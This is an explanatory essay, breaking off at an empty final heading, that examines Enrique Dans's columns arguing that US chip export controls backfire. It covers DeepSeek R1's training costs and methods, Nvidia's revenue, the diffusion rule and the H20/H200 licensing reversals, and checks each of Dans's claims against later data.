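# Enrique Dans on DeepSeek, Chinese AI and US chip export controls

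## Huawei's 2023 phone and the origin of Dans's argument against chip controls

Enrique Dans is professor of innovation at IE University in Spain. He keeps a technology blog in Spanish, publishes English versions of his posts on Medium, and writes a weekly column for Invertia, the business section of the newspaper El Español. He often writes about US export controls, which are meant to hold back Chinese technology by forbidding companies to sell certain chips and chipmaking machines abroad or requiring them to get a licence first. Dans thinks these controls speed up China's progress because they force it to economise and build its own technology. He set out this backfire argument in a September 2023 column about a Huawei phone.

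### Chips, machines and controls

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, so developers use graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations at once. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, reports that the leading models need thousands or even tens of thousands of GPUs and that the American company Nvidia has over 80% of the GPU market. People in the field call the calculating capacity that developers buy this way "compute". A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and more time to move data between chips.

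Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. As the commentator EMC² (2026) explains in *The Chip of the Iceberg*, its engineers arrange transistors, or tiny switches, on a screen and save the finished design as a computer file. One of its Blackwell chips has 208 billion transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips from these files, and it needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to do so. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and no other company sells anything like them.

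"Seven nanometres" is the name of a generation of chip manufacturing. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and the number once referred to the size of a real feature on the chip. It no longer does, but a lower number still means smaller transistors, so more of them fit in the same area and each calculation uses less energy.

The United States can control this trade even when the seller is Dutch or Taiwanese. Every advanced chip plant relies on American designs, components or equipment, as the Spanish outlet Agenda Pública points out, and Washington claims authority over products that depend on them. Washington first targeted individual companies. According to *US–China Tech Rivalry*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the Commerce Department put the phone and network maker Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which bars companies from buying American goods without a licence, and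 added SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in December 2020. The first Trump administration also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting individual companies to restricting a whole technology. It barred Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their advanced AI chips to China, and restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then made the H800, a chip weakened to fall within the limits, and in October 2023 the administration tightened the limits to cover the H800 too. It added more controls on machines and software in December 2024. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued a rule that covered most of the world.

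### The column of 6 September 2023

Two years before the phone, Dans saw the matter rather differently. In *La clave de la fabricación de chips* (2021) ("The key to making chips"), he described the ASML machine with some awe. It took forty containers, twenty lorries and three Boeing 747s to deliver, was priced at 150 million dollars, and had cost over eight billion to develop. A rival might need a decade to copy it and might still fail. He called the machine a "llave de paso", a shut-off valve that affects what a country can make, and reported the common view that no country could manage chipmaking alone.

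The Huawei Mate 60 Pro changed Dans's emphasis. Huawei presented the phone quietly online in China while Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, was visiting the country, and Dans thought the timing was probably deliberate. The phone contained a seven-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9000S, a type of chip that most observers had believed Chinese manufacturers could not make.

In *Siete nanómetros… y bajando* (2023) ("Seven nanometres… and falling") Dans first draws a modest conclusion, that Chinese industry can keep advancing under a blockade. Then he asks whether it does so "even" under those conditions or "thanks" to them. A good deal hangs on the choice. A country can advance under controls and still advance more slowly than it would have without them, in which case the controls work. Dans wants the stronger reading, and his reasons for it come to something like this:

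1. The United States denies China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and leans on its trading partners to do the same.
2. The whole country, "from the government to the last of the engineers", takes this as a challenge.
3. Chinese companies must make at home what they used to buy abroad, so domestic suppliers gain customers who would otherwise have gone to foreign ones.
4. The state pays. Dans counts more than 40 billion dollars put into chip manufacturing, together with pressure on firms to compete and a drive against the corruption that had held the industry back for years.
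5. Chinese chipmakers end up more competitive than they would have been if China had simply gone on importing.
6. The United States therefore undermines the lead it meant to protect, and trade war is "apparently, a losing bet".

(The remark about customers in step 3 is only implicit in the column, but the argument needs it.)

Anyone can check steps 1 to 4. The argument depends on step 5, which compares the real China with a China that never faced controls, and the phone is not enough evidence to make that comparison. Some of China's effort certainly predated the controls of October 2022. Beijing had launched its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, years earlier, and SMIC had already shipped a simple seven-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining. The Entity List and the ban on ASML's best machines were in force by then, so a defender of Dans can reply that China was already under pressure. Even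 so, a policy that China had adopted anyway is not an effect of the controls.

Dans supports his argument by comparing China with Cuba, where decades of American embargo have left ancient cars and very skilful mechanics. He doubts that a blockade will do the same to China, which has one of the most advanced car fleets in the world and leads in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. The comparison is fair as a point about China's capacity, but it is weaker evidence that chip controls backfire, because China built those industries without the pressure of an embargo, while trading freely with the rest of the world. Chips may also be a harder case. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, argued on the podcast ChinaTalk that AI chips differ from the other industries China has developed domestically.

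Dans ends with a forecast but gives no date for it. He writes that it would not be strange if Chinese industry, with money, good engineers, its own patents and a will "bordering on patriotism", advanced "nanometre by nanometre" until it became truly competitive.

### Errors in the column

Dans first names the right phone, then twice calls it the P60 Pro, a different Huawei model from the spring of 2023. The mistake is awkward because the P60 Pro used a processor that the American company Qualcomm designed and TSMC made, so it would have been evidence of Huawei's dependence on foreign chips.

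He also says TSMC had been making chips at around one and two nanometres "for some time". In September 2023 TSMC's most advanced process in volume production was three nanometres, and it began two-nanometre production only at the end of 2025. The mistake weakens his own argument, because it makes China's lag look longer than it was.

The figure of 40 billion dollars is the right order of magnitude but is now too low. IDSA puts the 2024 third phase of China's national chip fund alone at 47.5 billion dollars.

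The word "blockade" needs care because, as Dans notes, ASML expected to go on shipping some of its machines to China until the end of 2023. SMIC made the Kirin 9000S with older ASML equipment that uses deep ultraviolet light. This light is too coarse to print seven-nanometre features in one go, so the manufacturer prints a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer working chips come out of each silicon wafer. The technique was already known, and TSMC's first seven-nanometre process, in 2018, also did without extreme ultraviolet light. The phone proved that SMIC could reach the level that imported older machines allow, which many people had doubted, but it left open how far SMIC could get beyond that level.

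### The forecast against the position in 2026

Three years later, on 7 September 2026, Huawei presented the Kirin 9050 Pro, which raises the performance of its top phones by 42%, according to the Communist Party's newspaper in *Huawei lanza el chip Kirin 9050 Pro de alto rendimiento* (Diario del Pueblo, 2026). The Mate 90 phones followed in October, with a design technique that Huawei calls LogicFolding, as Ricca (2026) reports in *Huawei despliega todo su potencial con los nuevos Mate 90*. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, has presented the thinking behind its new chips as the first new principle that China has offered the world's chip industry. Huawei's search for gains in design fits what Dans expected, because a company that cannot shrink its transistors at the normal pace has good reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

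Chinese chipmakers have been slow to move to smaller processes. SMIC got below seven nanometres with a Huawei phone chip of late 2025, but its improved process packs transistors less densely than the five-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Khalid (2026) cites new Huawei plants in Shenzhen as proof that Washington's bet has gone wrong. Yet those plants were aiming for commercial production at seven nanometres in 2026, the generation Huawei had already put in a phone in 2023, while TSMC has gone from three nanometres to two. China's chipmakers still lack the tool Dans described in 2021, ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine, and they feel its absence, as Ricca (2026) writes in *Ante los vetos de EEUU sobre las máquinas para fabricar chips*.

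On volume the forecast does better. Garcia Garcia (2026), in *Noticias de #semiconductores de la semana 43/2026*, gives figures for AI chips sold in China in the first half of the year:

| Supplier | Chips sold | Share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| Cambricon and other Chinese makers | not given | under 10% each |

Nvidia's sales had fallen by 44%. Step 3 of the backfire argument, the transfer of customers to domestic suppliers, has clearly happened. It is less clear that Huawei won those customers by being competitive. Few units of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip than the versions weakened for China, reach the country, and Garcia Garcia sometimes blames the American government for this and sometimes the Chinese government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million units of another Nvidia processor,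 the RTX PRO 5500, for over $35 billion. Nvidia will fill at most a tenth of those orders because it prefers to use its production capacity for better chips. The shares in the table imply a market of about two million chips in six months, so three Chinese companies have ordered about one and a half times that number of a single second-rank Nvidia product. It seems that they either don't consider the domestic chips equivalent or can't get enough of them.

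Unit counts also overstate Huawei's position, because its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 would perform about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That is roughly half the rating of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and Nvidia has since released much faster chips. Qué!'s *Huawei y sus chips de IA* (2026) reports that Huawei is assembling a set of chip-design tools that doesn't rely on American suppliers, and that it promises leading performance only in 2031.

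In *On US – PRC Chip Competition*, Cowhig (2026) posted a translation in November 2026 of an article from the Chinese site Red Song Society. The article argues that the relative gap between Chinese and American chips is narrowing while the absolute gap widens, which gives each side some support. To use invented numbers, if American performance rises from 100 to 300 and Chinese performance from 20 to 90, China has moved from a fifth of the American level to nearly a third, but the distance between them has grown from 80 to 210. The relative gap is useful for judging whether Chinese industry is improving, but the absolute gap probably matters more to a developer who has to train a model against American competitors.

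The forecast has been about half right. Chinese chipmaking has advanced, slowly and at great expense, and it supplies a large part of the home market. But it is not yet "truly competitive", at least not in AI chips.

### The AI diffusion rule

The rule of 13 January 2025 was titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). It was meant to stop China from getting through other countries what it could not buy directly. Goldman describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no limits. China, Russia and others already under restrictions remained barred. All other countries, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced a cap on the number of AI chips they could import, which a government could raise through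 an agreement with Washington. The rule also covered transfers of proprietary models' parameters.

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027, which the news site ForkLog equated to nearly 50,000 H100 chips. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units, so 50,000 of them have just over 790 million.

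Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, objected at once. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Dans wrote about the rule on his blog the next day, 14 January, six days before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that became his favourite example. His 2023 argument that controls backfire applies to this rule too, because a cap on Poland or Mexico gives those countries a reason to want a supplier outside Washington's control. But in January 2025 Huawei had few AI chips to spare for them.

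The caps were never tested, because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The route through third countries stayed open until the department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres (Ensegundos.do, *EEUU bloquea el acceso indirecto de China a chips de IA estadounidenses*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre that provides compute to Chinese companies, even if the customer connects remotely or buys access from a reseller (Maldonado, *EEUU pone licencia al alquiler de chips y blinda su seguridad*, 2026). This requirement depends on who uses the chips, whereas the 2025 rule limited the supply to whole countries.

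Dans did not consider rented compute in 2023. A Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to economise on compute and less reason to buy from Huawei. While such rentals were possible, the pressure that steps 2 and 3 depend on was therefore weaker than the word "blockade" implies.

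## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025: cost, efficiency and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded and funded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September 2024. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and charged for access, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows nearly any use, so anyone could download and run the model. Dans wrote about R1 three times in sixteen days.

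### Three texts in two weeks

In a late January blog post, *Deepseek y la supremacía del código abierto* (2025) ("Deepseek and the supremacy of open source"), Dans presented R1 as proof of his backfire argument. He wrote that R1 was more powerful than o1 and that DeepSeek had spent only six million dollars to train it, 3% of the cost of comparable models. He attributed the success to the pressure to economise and to open source, which he called "simply superior" as a way of developing anything. He also described DeepSeek's cluster of chips as enormous, which is odd given what he wrote a few days later.

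His Invertia column of 29 January, *El avance de la inteligencia artificial y sus complejas implicaciones* (2025) ("The advance of artificial intelligence and its complex implications"), appeared two days after a collapse in technology shares. It goes further than the post:

- DeepSeek trained R1 with "only some ten thousand" Nvidia chips, which it obtained despite the restrictions.
- The training cost between 3% and 5% of what OpenAI had paid.
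- R1 "seems" to beat the best Western models. Later in the column it is simply better than OpenAI's.
- Since developers can get such results with far fewer chips, Nvidia's sales will "undoubtedly" fall, and so will the electricity that training consumes.
- The Americans, who have plenty of everything, are "the wasteful ones", while China stands for frugality, which makes more sense in the medium term.

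He hedged once, writing that the case for OpenAI's valuation could crack if DeepSeek's efficiency was real.

A week later the alarm had gone. In *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), his column of 5 February, Dans mocked the market's "crazy reactions" and the analysts who love an easy story, as if a bubble had burst. A Chinese company had got hold of some Nvidia chips and found a more efficient and mathematically cleverer way to train a model, and many others would now adopt it. For companies that use AI, he thought, nothing had changed. They should "give OpenAI the boot", install DeepSeek and save money, and if OpenAI brought out something better the following week, they should test that and switch back if it was worth the price. (OpenAI had in fact released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January.)

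The advice is sensible, and a customer can gain from cheap models even if Nvidia loses. But Dans did not mention that he had given much the same simple account himself a week earlier, in which he used the word "undoubtedly".

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. Most of the savings are in V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes them in detail.

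The largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary model uses every parameter to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Much of the network consists of layers containing small sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a component called the router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, while a shared part of the layer processes every token. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing only about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using every parameter would require. The router can keep selecting the same few experts and leave the rest idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score and lowers that correction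 after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, the training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. To generate each token, a model uses two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it stores in every layer for each earlier token. In a long conversation, these lists fill the chip's memory. V3 stores one short compressed list per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. With V3's dimensions, this reduces storage from 32,768 numbers per token and layer to 576. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it helps to explain DeepSeek's low prices more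 than its low training cost.

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with eight-bit numbers, which take half the memory and can be processed about twice as fast on its chips, and kept higher precision for the steps where rounding errors would build up. It also worked around the main weakness of the H800, its slow links to other chips. The model's experts are spread across different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and DeepSeek scheduled the work so that each chip calculates on one batch while the data for another is on its way.

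*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the use of mixture of experts in language systems to Google's GShard in 2020 and to Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough". DeepSeek's engineering has a stronger claim to be new, since the company was the first to show that eight-bit training works on a model of this size.

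R1 adds reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure. The developers give V3's base version questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and programming tasks. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward *r*. The score of answer *i* is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

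*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example ignores.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The usual method trains a second model, of about the same size, to predict how well an answer will do. DeepSeek uses the group's average instead, which saves the computing needed for a second model.

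DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with this method alone and no human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

### The cost of V3 and R1

The famous figure of 5.6 million dollars comes from the V3 report, which DeepSeek published a month before R1. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 itself until the revised version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. For both figures, DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for two dollars an hour.

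| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

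Dans attributed V3's cost to R1. The figure happened to be nearly right, because R1 is built on V3 and the two together cost $5.87 million.

He chose a poor comparison. DeepSeek writes in the V3 report that its sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips. V3 trained on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. At a plausible 30,000 dollars each, those chips would have cost about 60 million dollars. The R1 sum also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips.

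If DeepSeek's six million dollars was 3% to 5% of the cost of o1, then o1 cost between 120 million and 200 million dollars. OpenAI has never published the cost, so nobody outside the company can check this. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a cost of about 100 million dollars for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024. V3's share would then be 5.6%, close to Dans's range, but this compares the rental cost of one final training run with an outside estimate that may include much more. Dans's range may instead come from prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output and OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, a ratio of 3.7%. That ratio matters to customers, but it depends on profit margins as well as costs, so it is a poor guide to training costs.

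### Ten thousand chips and the best model

V3 was trained on 2,048 chips and R1 on 512, so ten thousand is too many for the training runs. High-Flyer had bought about ten thousand A100s by 2021, and Dans or his sources may have confused that purchase with the number of chips used for training. "Despite the restrictions" is misleading for the chips that DeepSeek says it used, because High-Flyer bought its A100s before the United States restricted them, and the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023.

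DeepSeek probably had many other chips. At the end of January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. That June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which US rules barred from China. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Outsiders can't settle this. Dans described DeepSeek's hardware as "a handful" of chips on 29 January and as an enormous cluster in his blog post, and the second description fits the evidence better. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 and is weaker mainly in its links to other chips.

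His claim that R1 beat OpenAI's best model is about half true. He linked to a TechCrunch article whose headline reports only that DeepSeek claimed a win "on certain benchmarks". The R1 paper gives scores for R1 and OpenAI's o1 on ten tests, and each model leads on five. R1 leads by 79.8% to 79.2% on AIME and by 49.2% to 48.9% on a test of repairing real software, margins too small to mean much. o1 wins more clearly, by 75.7% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions and by 47.0% to 30.1% on short factual ones. On 24 January, R1 ranked level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, once the ranking was adjusted for style. OpenAI had also announced o1's stronger successor, o3, in December but had not yet released it. It was still remarkable that R1 equalled the best reasoning model the public could use, four months after the first such model appeared.

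### The fall in Nvidia's shares and the rise in its sales

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and it lost about 600 billion dollars in market value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. Apple and Meta closed higher that day, although Dans reported that practically every American technology company with an interest in AI had fallen. Investors evidently saw that cheaper AI might help companies that buy chips, even if it hurt Nvidia.

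Nvidia's financial quarter had ended the day before, so that quarter is a convenient baseline for his forecast. Nvidia published its latest results on 17 November 2026.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue has almost tripled since the quarter before the crash. Data centres now bring in 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so the growth doesn't come from gamers. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this outlook assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China.

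Dans predicted that Nvidia's sales would go down, and he was wrong. Nvidia might have sold even more without DeepSeek, but nobody can observe that, and it wouldn't make his prediction correct.

He wrongly assumed that the amount of AI work would stay the same while each piece of it needed fewer chips. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power made it worth using engines in many more places. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited Jevons as news of DeepSeek spread.

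Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a new method gets *e* times as much work out of each chip, and the price of the work falls in proportion. If demand has a price elasticity of *ε* (a 1% cut in price raises use by about *ε*%), customers will want *e*^*ε* times as much work, and the number of chips they need changes by a factor of *e*^(*ε* − 1). Dans's forecast therefore requires an elasticity below one. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the number of chips needed halves if the elasticity is 0.7 and doubles if it is 1.3.

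There were good reasons to expect chip sales to grow. Reasoning models like R1 use far more compute on each answer than earlier chatbots, because they write out thousands of tokens of reasoning. The companies that Dans told to install R1 on their own machines also needed chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, the full model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100s, although DeepSeek also released much smaller versions. In his 5 February column, Dans also predicted that AI would reach every sector and that companies would run systems of AI agents on several models at once, which would probably increase chip sales.

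Nvidia's results fit the Jevons effect but don't prove it, because the big technology companies were already raising their spending on data centres before R1 and might have bought as many chips without DeepSeek.

Dans's judgement of Nvidia had been sounder six months earlier. In his column of 3 July 2024, *Nvidia y el cambio de era* ("Nvidia and the change of era"), he compared Nvidia to a seller of shovels in a gold rush. He compared AI to the internet, which had spread to every company despite the dot-com crash, and called talk of a ceiling for Nvidia's shares "premature, to say the least".

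### Efficiency and scaling

Dans was wrong about Nvidia's sales, but he could still be right that efficiency matters more than scaling, which means improving models by using more compute and data. He repeated the argument in October 2025, when he described American companies as bent on a permanent race to accumulate processors and contrasted them with DeepSeek, which had just found another way to reduce the compute that attention requires.

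Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to separate the two. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then fitted a simple equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* measures how good its developer's methods are. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with the same methods at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. At that rate, the whole field reaches Dans's 5%, a twentyfold saving, in about 20 months.

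The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods account for about 0.3 of that, leaving roughly 0.25 for additional compute, so both contributed a lot, efficiency somewhat more than scaling. These numbers are rough. The yearly saving could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama family, and the equation assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally.

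Newer evidence favours efficiency more strongly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, so he knows figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this count includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less". Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. By the rule of thumb above, V3 took about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations.

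This supports Dans's point about efficiency but undermines his contrast between countries. One of the leading American companies has made much of its progress through better methods, and its models used less compute than outsiders had assumed. The gains also began before R1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, and loosely links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI brought to market first.

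A lab that spends little on its final training run can also need a great many chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. DeepSeek left the cost of such experiments out of its 5.6 million dollar figure.

The idea that frugality wins faces another difficulty, because rivals can copy frugal methods. Dans expected many other developers to adopt DeepSeek's methods, and DeepSeek made that easy by publishing them. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, a method that everyone adopts raises *b* for everyone, so the gap between two developers then depends only on their compute. A developer with ten times as much compute leads by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier. The lead is six months with the lowest value of *k* among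 the three Llama families and ten months with the highest. A company with few chips can keep up only if it continues to find better methods as its rivals copy the old ones.

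## The H20 reversal and the dispute over whether chip controls work

### Amodei's essay and Dans's reply

Within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost, but denied that this was a reason to let China have more chips.

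Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. He says developers spend the savings on training smarter models, because those are worth so much more, so efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips. He expected AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and perhaps pull ahead. Otherwise the United States and its allies would lead for a while, and possibly for good, since such systems can help build their successors. Amodei thinks only well-enforced controls can keep millions of chips out of China.

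He argued that DeepSeek is not a counterexample because it wasn't short of chips. He estimated that the 50,000 chips it reportedly had were worth about a billion dollars, and guessed that the big American developers had only two or three times as many. He concluded that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated, which contradicts Dans.

Nvidia's sales since then bear out the first part of this argument. The figure of "millions of chips" looks less well supported. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's own 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 that sustains 40% of its rated 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so roughly 29,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. That is fewer chips than DeepSeek reportedly had at the start of 2025. Controls that hold a Chinese company to tens of thousands of chips may therefore not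 stop it from training one strong model, but they may still limit how many ideas it can test and how many people can use the result.

Dans replied on his blog on 3 February 2025. According to a machine-generated summary on a podcast page, he accused Amodei of self-interest and defended competition and collaboration. Amodei does have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain if its Chinese rivals ran short of compute. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that any of them is false. Dans also applied the standard unevenly. Six months later he cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the harm the controls do, without mentioning that Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington dropped them.

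In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer responds to Amodei's argument. The engineer argues that in 2024 and 2025 any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level by following a well-established path. If so, a lasting American lead is unlikely. But the claim also weakens Dans's argument, because scarcity isn't needed to explain a result that any such team could have reached.

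Anthropic has kept to its position. In May 2026 it published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is about even with it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on this competition to religious doctrine and says the company won't consider contrary evidence.

### From the H20 to the H200

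Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 export rules restricted the H800. It performs about 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, less than a sixth of the H100's rate, so it is poor for training. But its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. A chip must read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 therefore runs trained models well, which matters most for reasoning models because their answers are long. This was one reason Amodei wanted the chip banned.

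In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed course in July, and Nvidia and AMD announced that they would resume sales after officials had assured them of permission, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. Weeks passed without a licence. The newsletter *Sneak Peak Saturday for 2025-08-09* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Huang met Trump on Wednesday 6 August and that the Commerce Department had begun issuing licences by Friday. That weekend it emerged that both companies had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China.

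Beijing then undermined the deal by sending Chinese companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20, especially for government work, as Hawkins and King reported in *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia's H20* (2025). Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Amodei told an interviewer at Davos that the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one. The US government takes its share through a 25% tariff, collected when the chips pass through the United States on their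 way from Taiwan to China. A tariff on imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

Few of the chips arrived. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first ones reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter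 and, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping any.

As of late 2026, the United States bans exports of its best chips to China and permits H200 exports case by case, though Nvidia has no plans to ship more H200s. Under the rule of 16 November on foreign data centres, a centre may provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million units of total processing performance before its suppliers need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is fewer than 800 H100 chips, at 15,832 units each, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

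### The column of 12 August 2025

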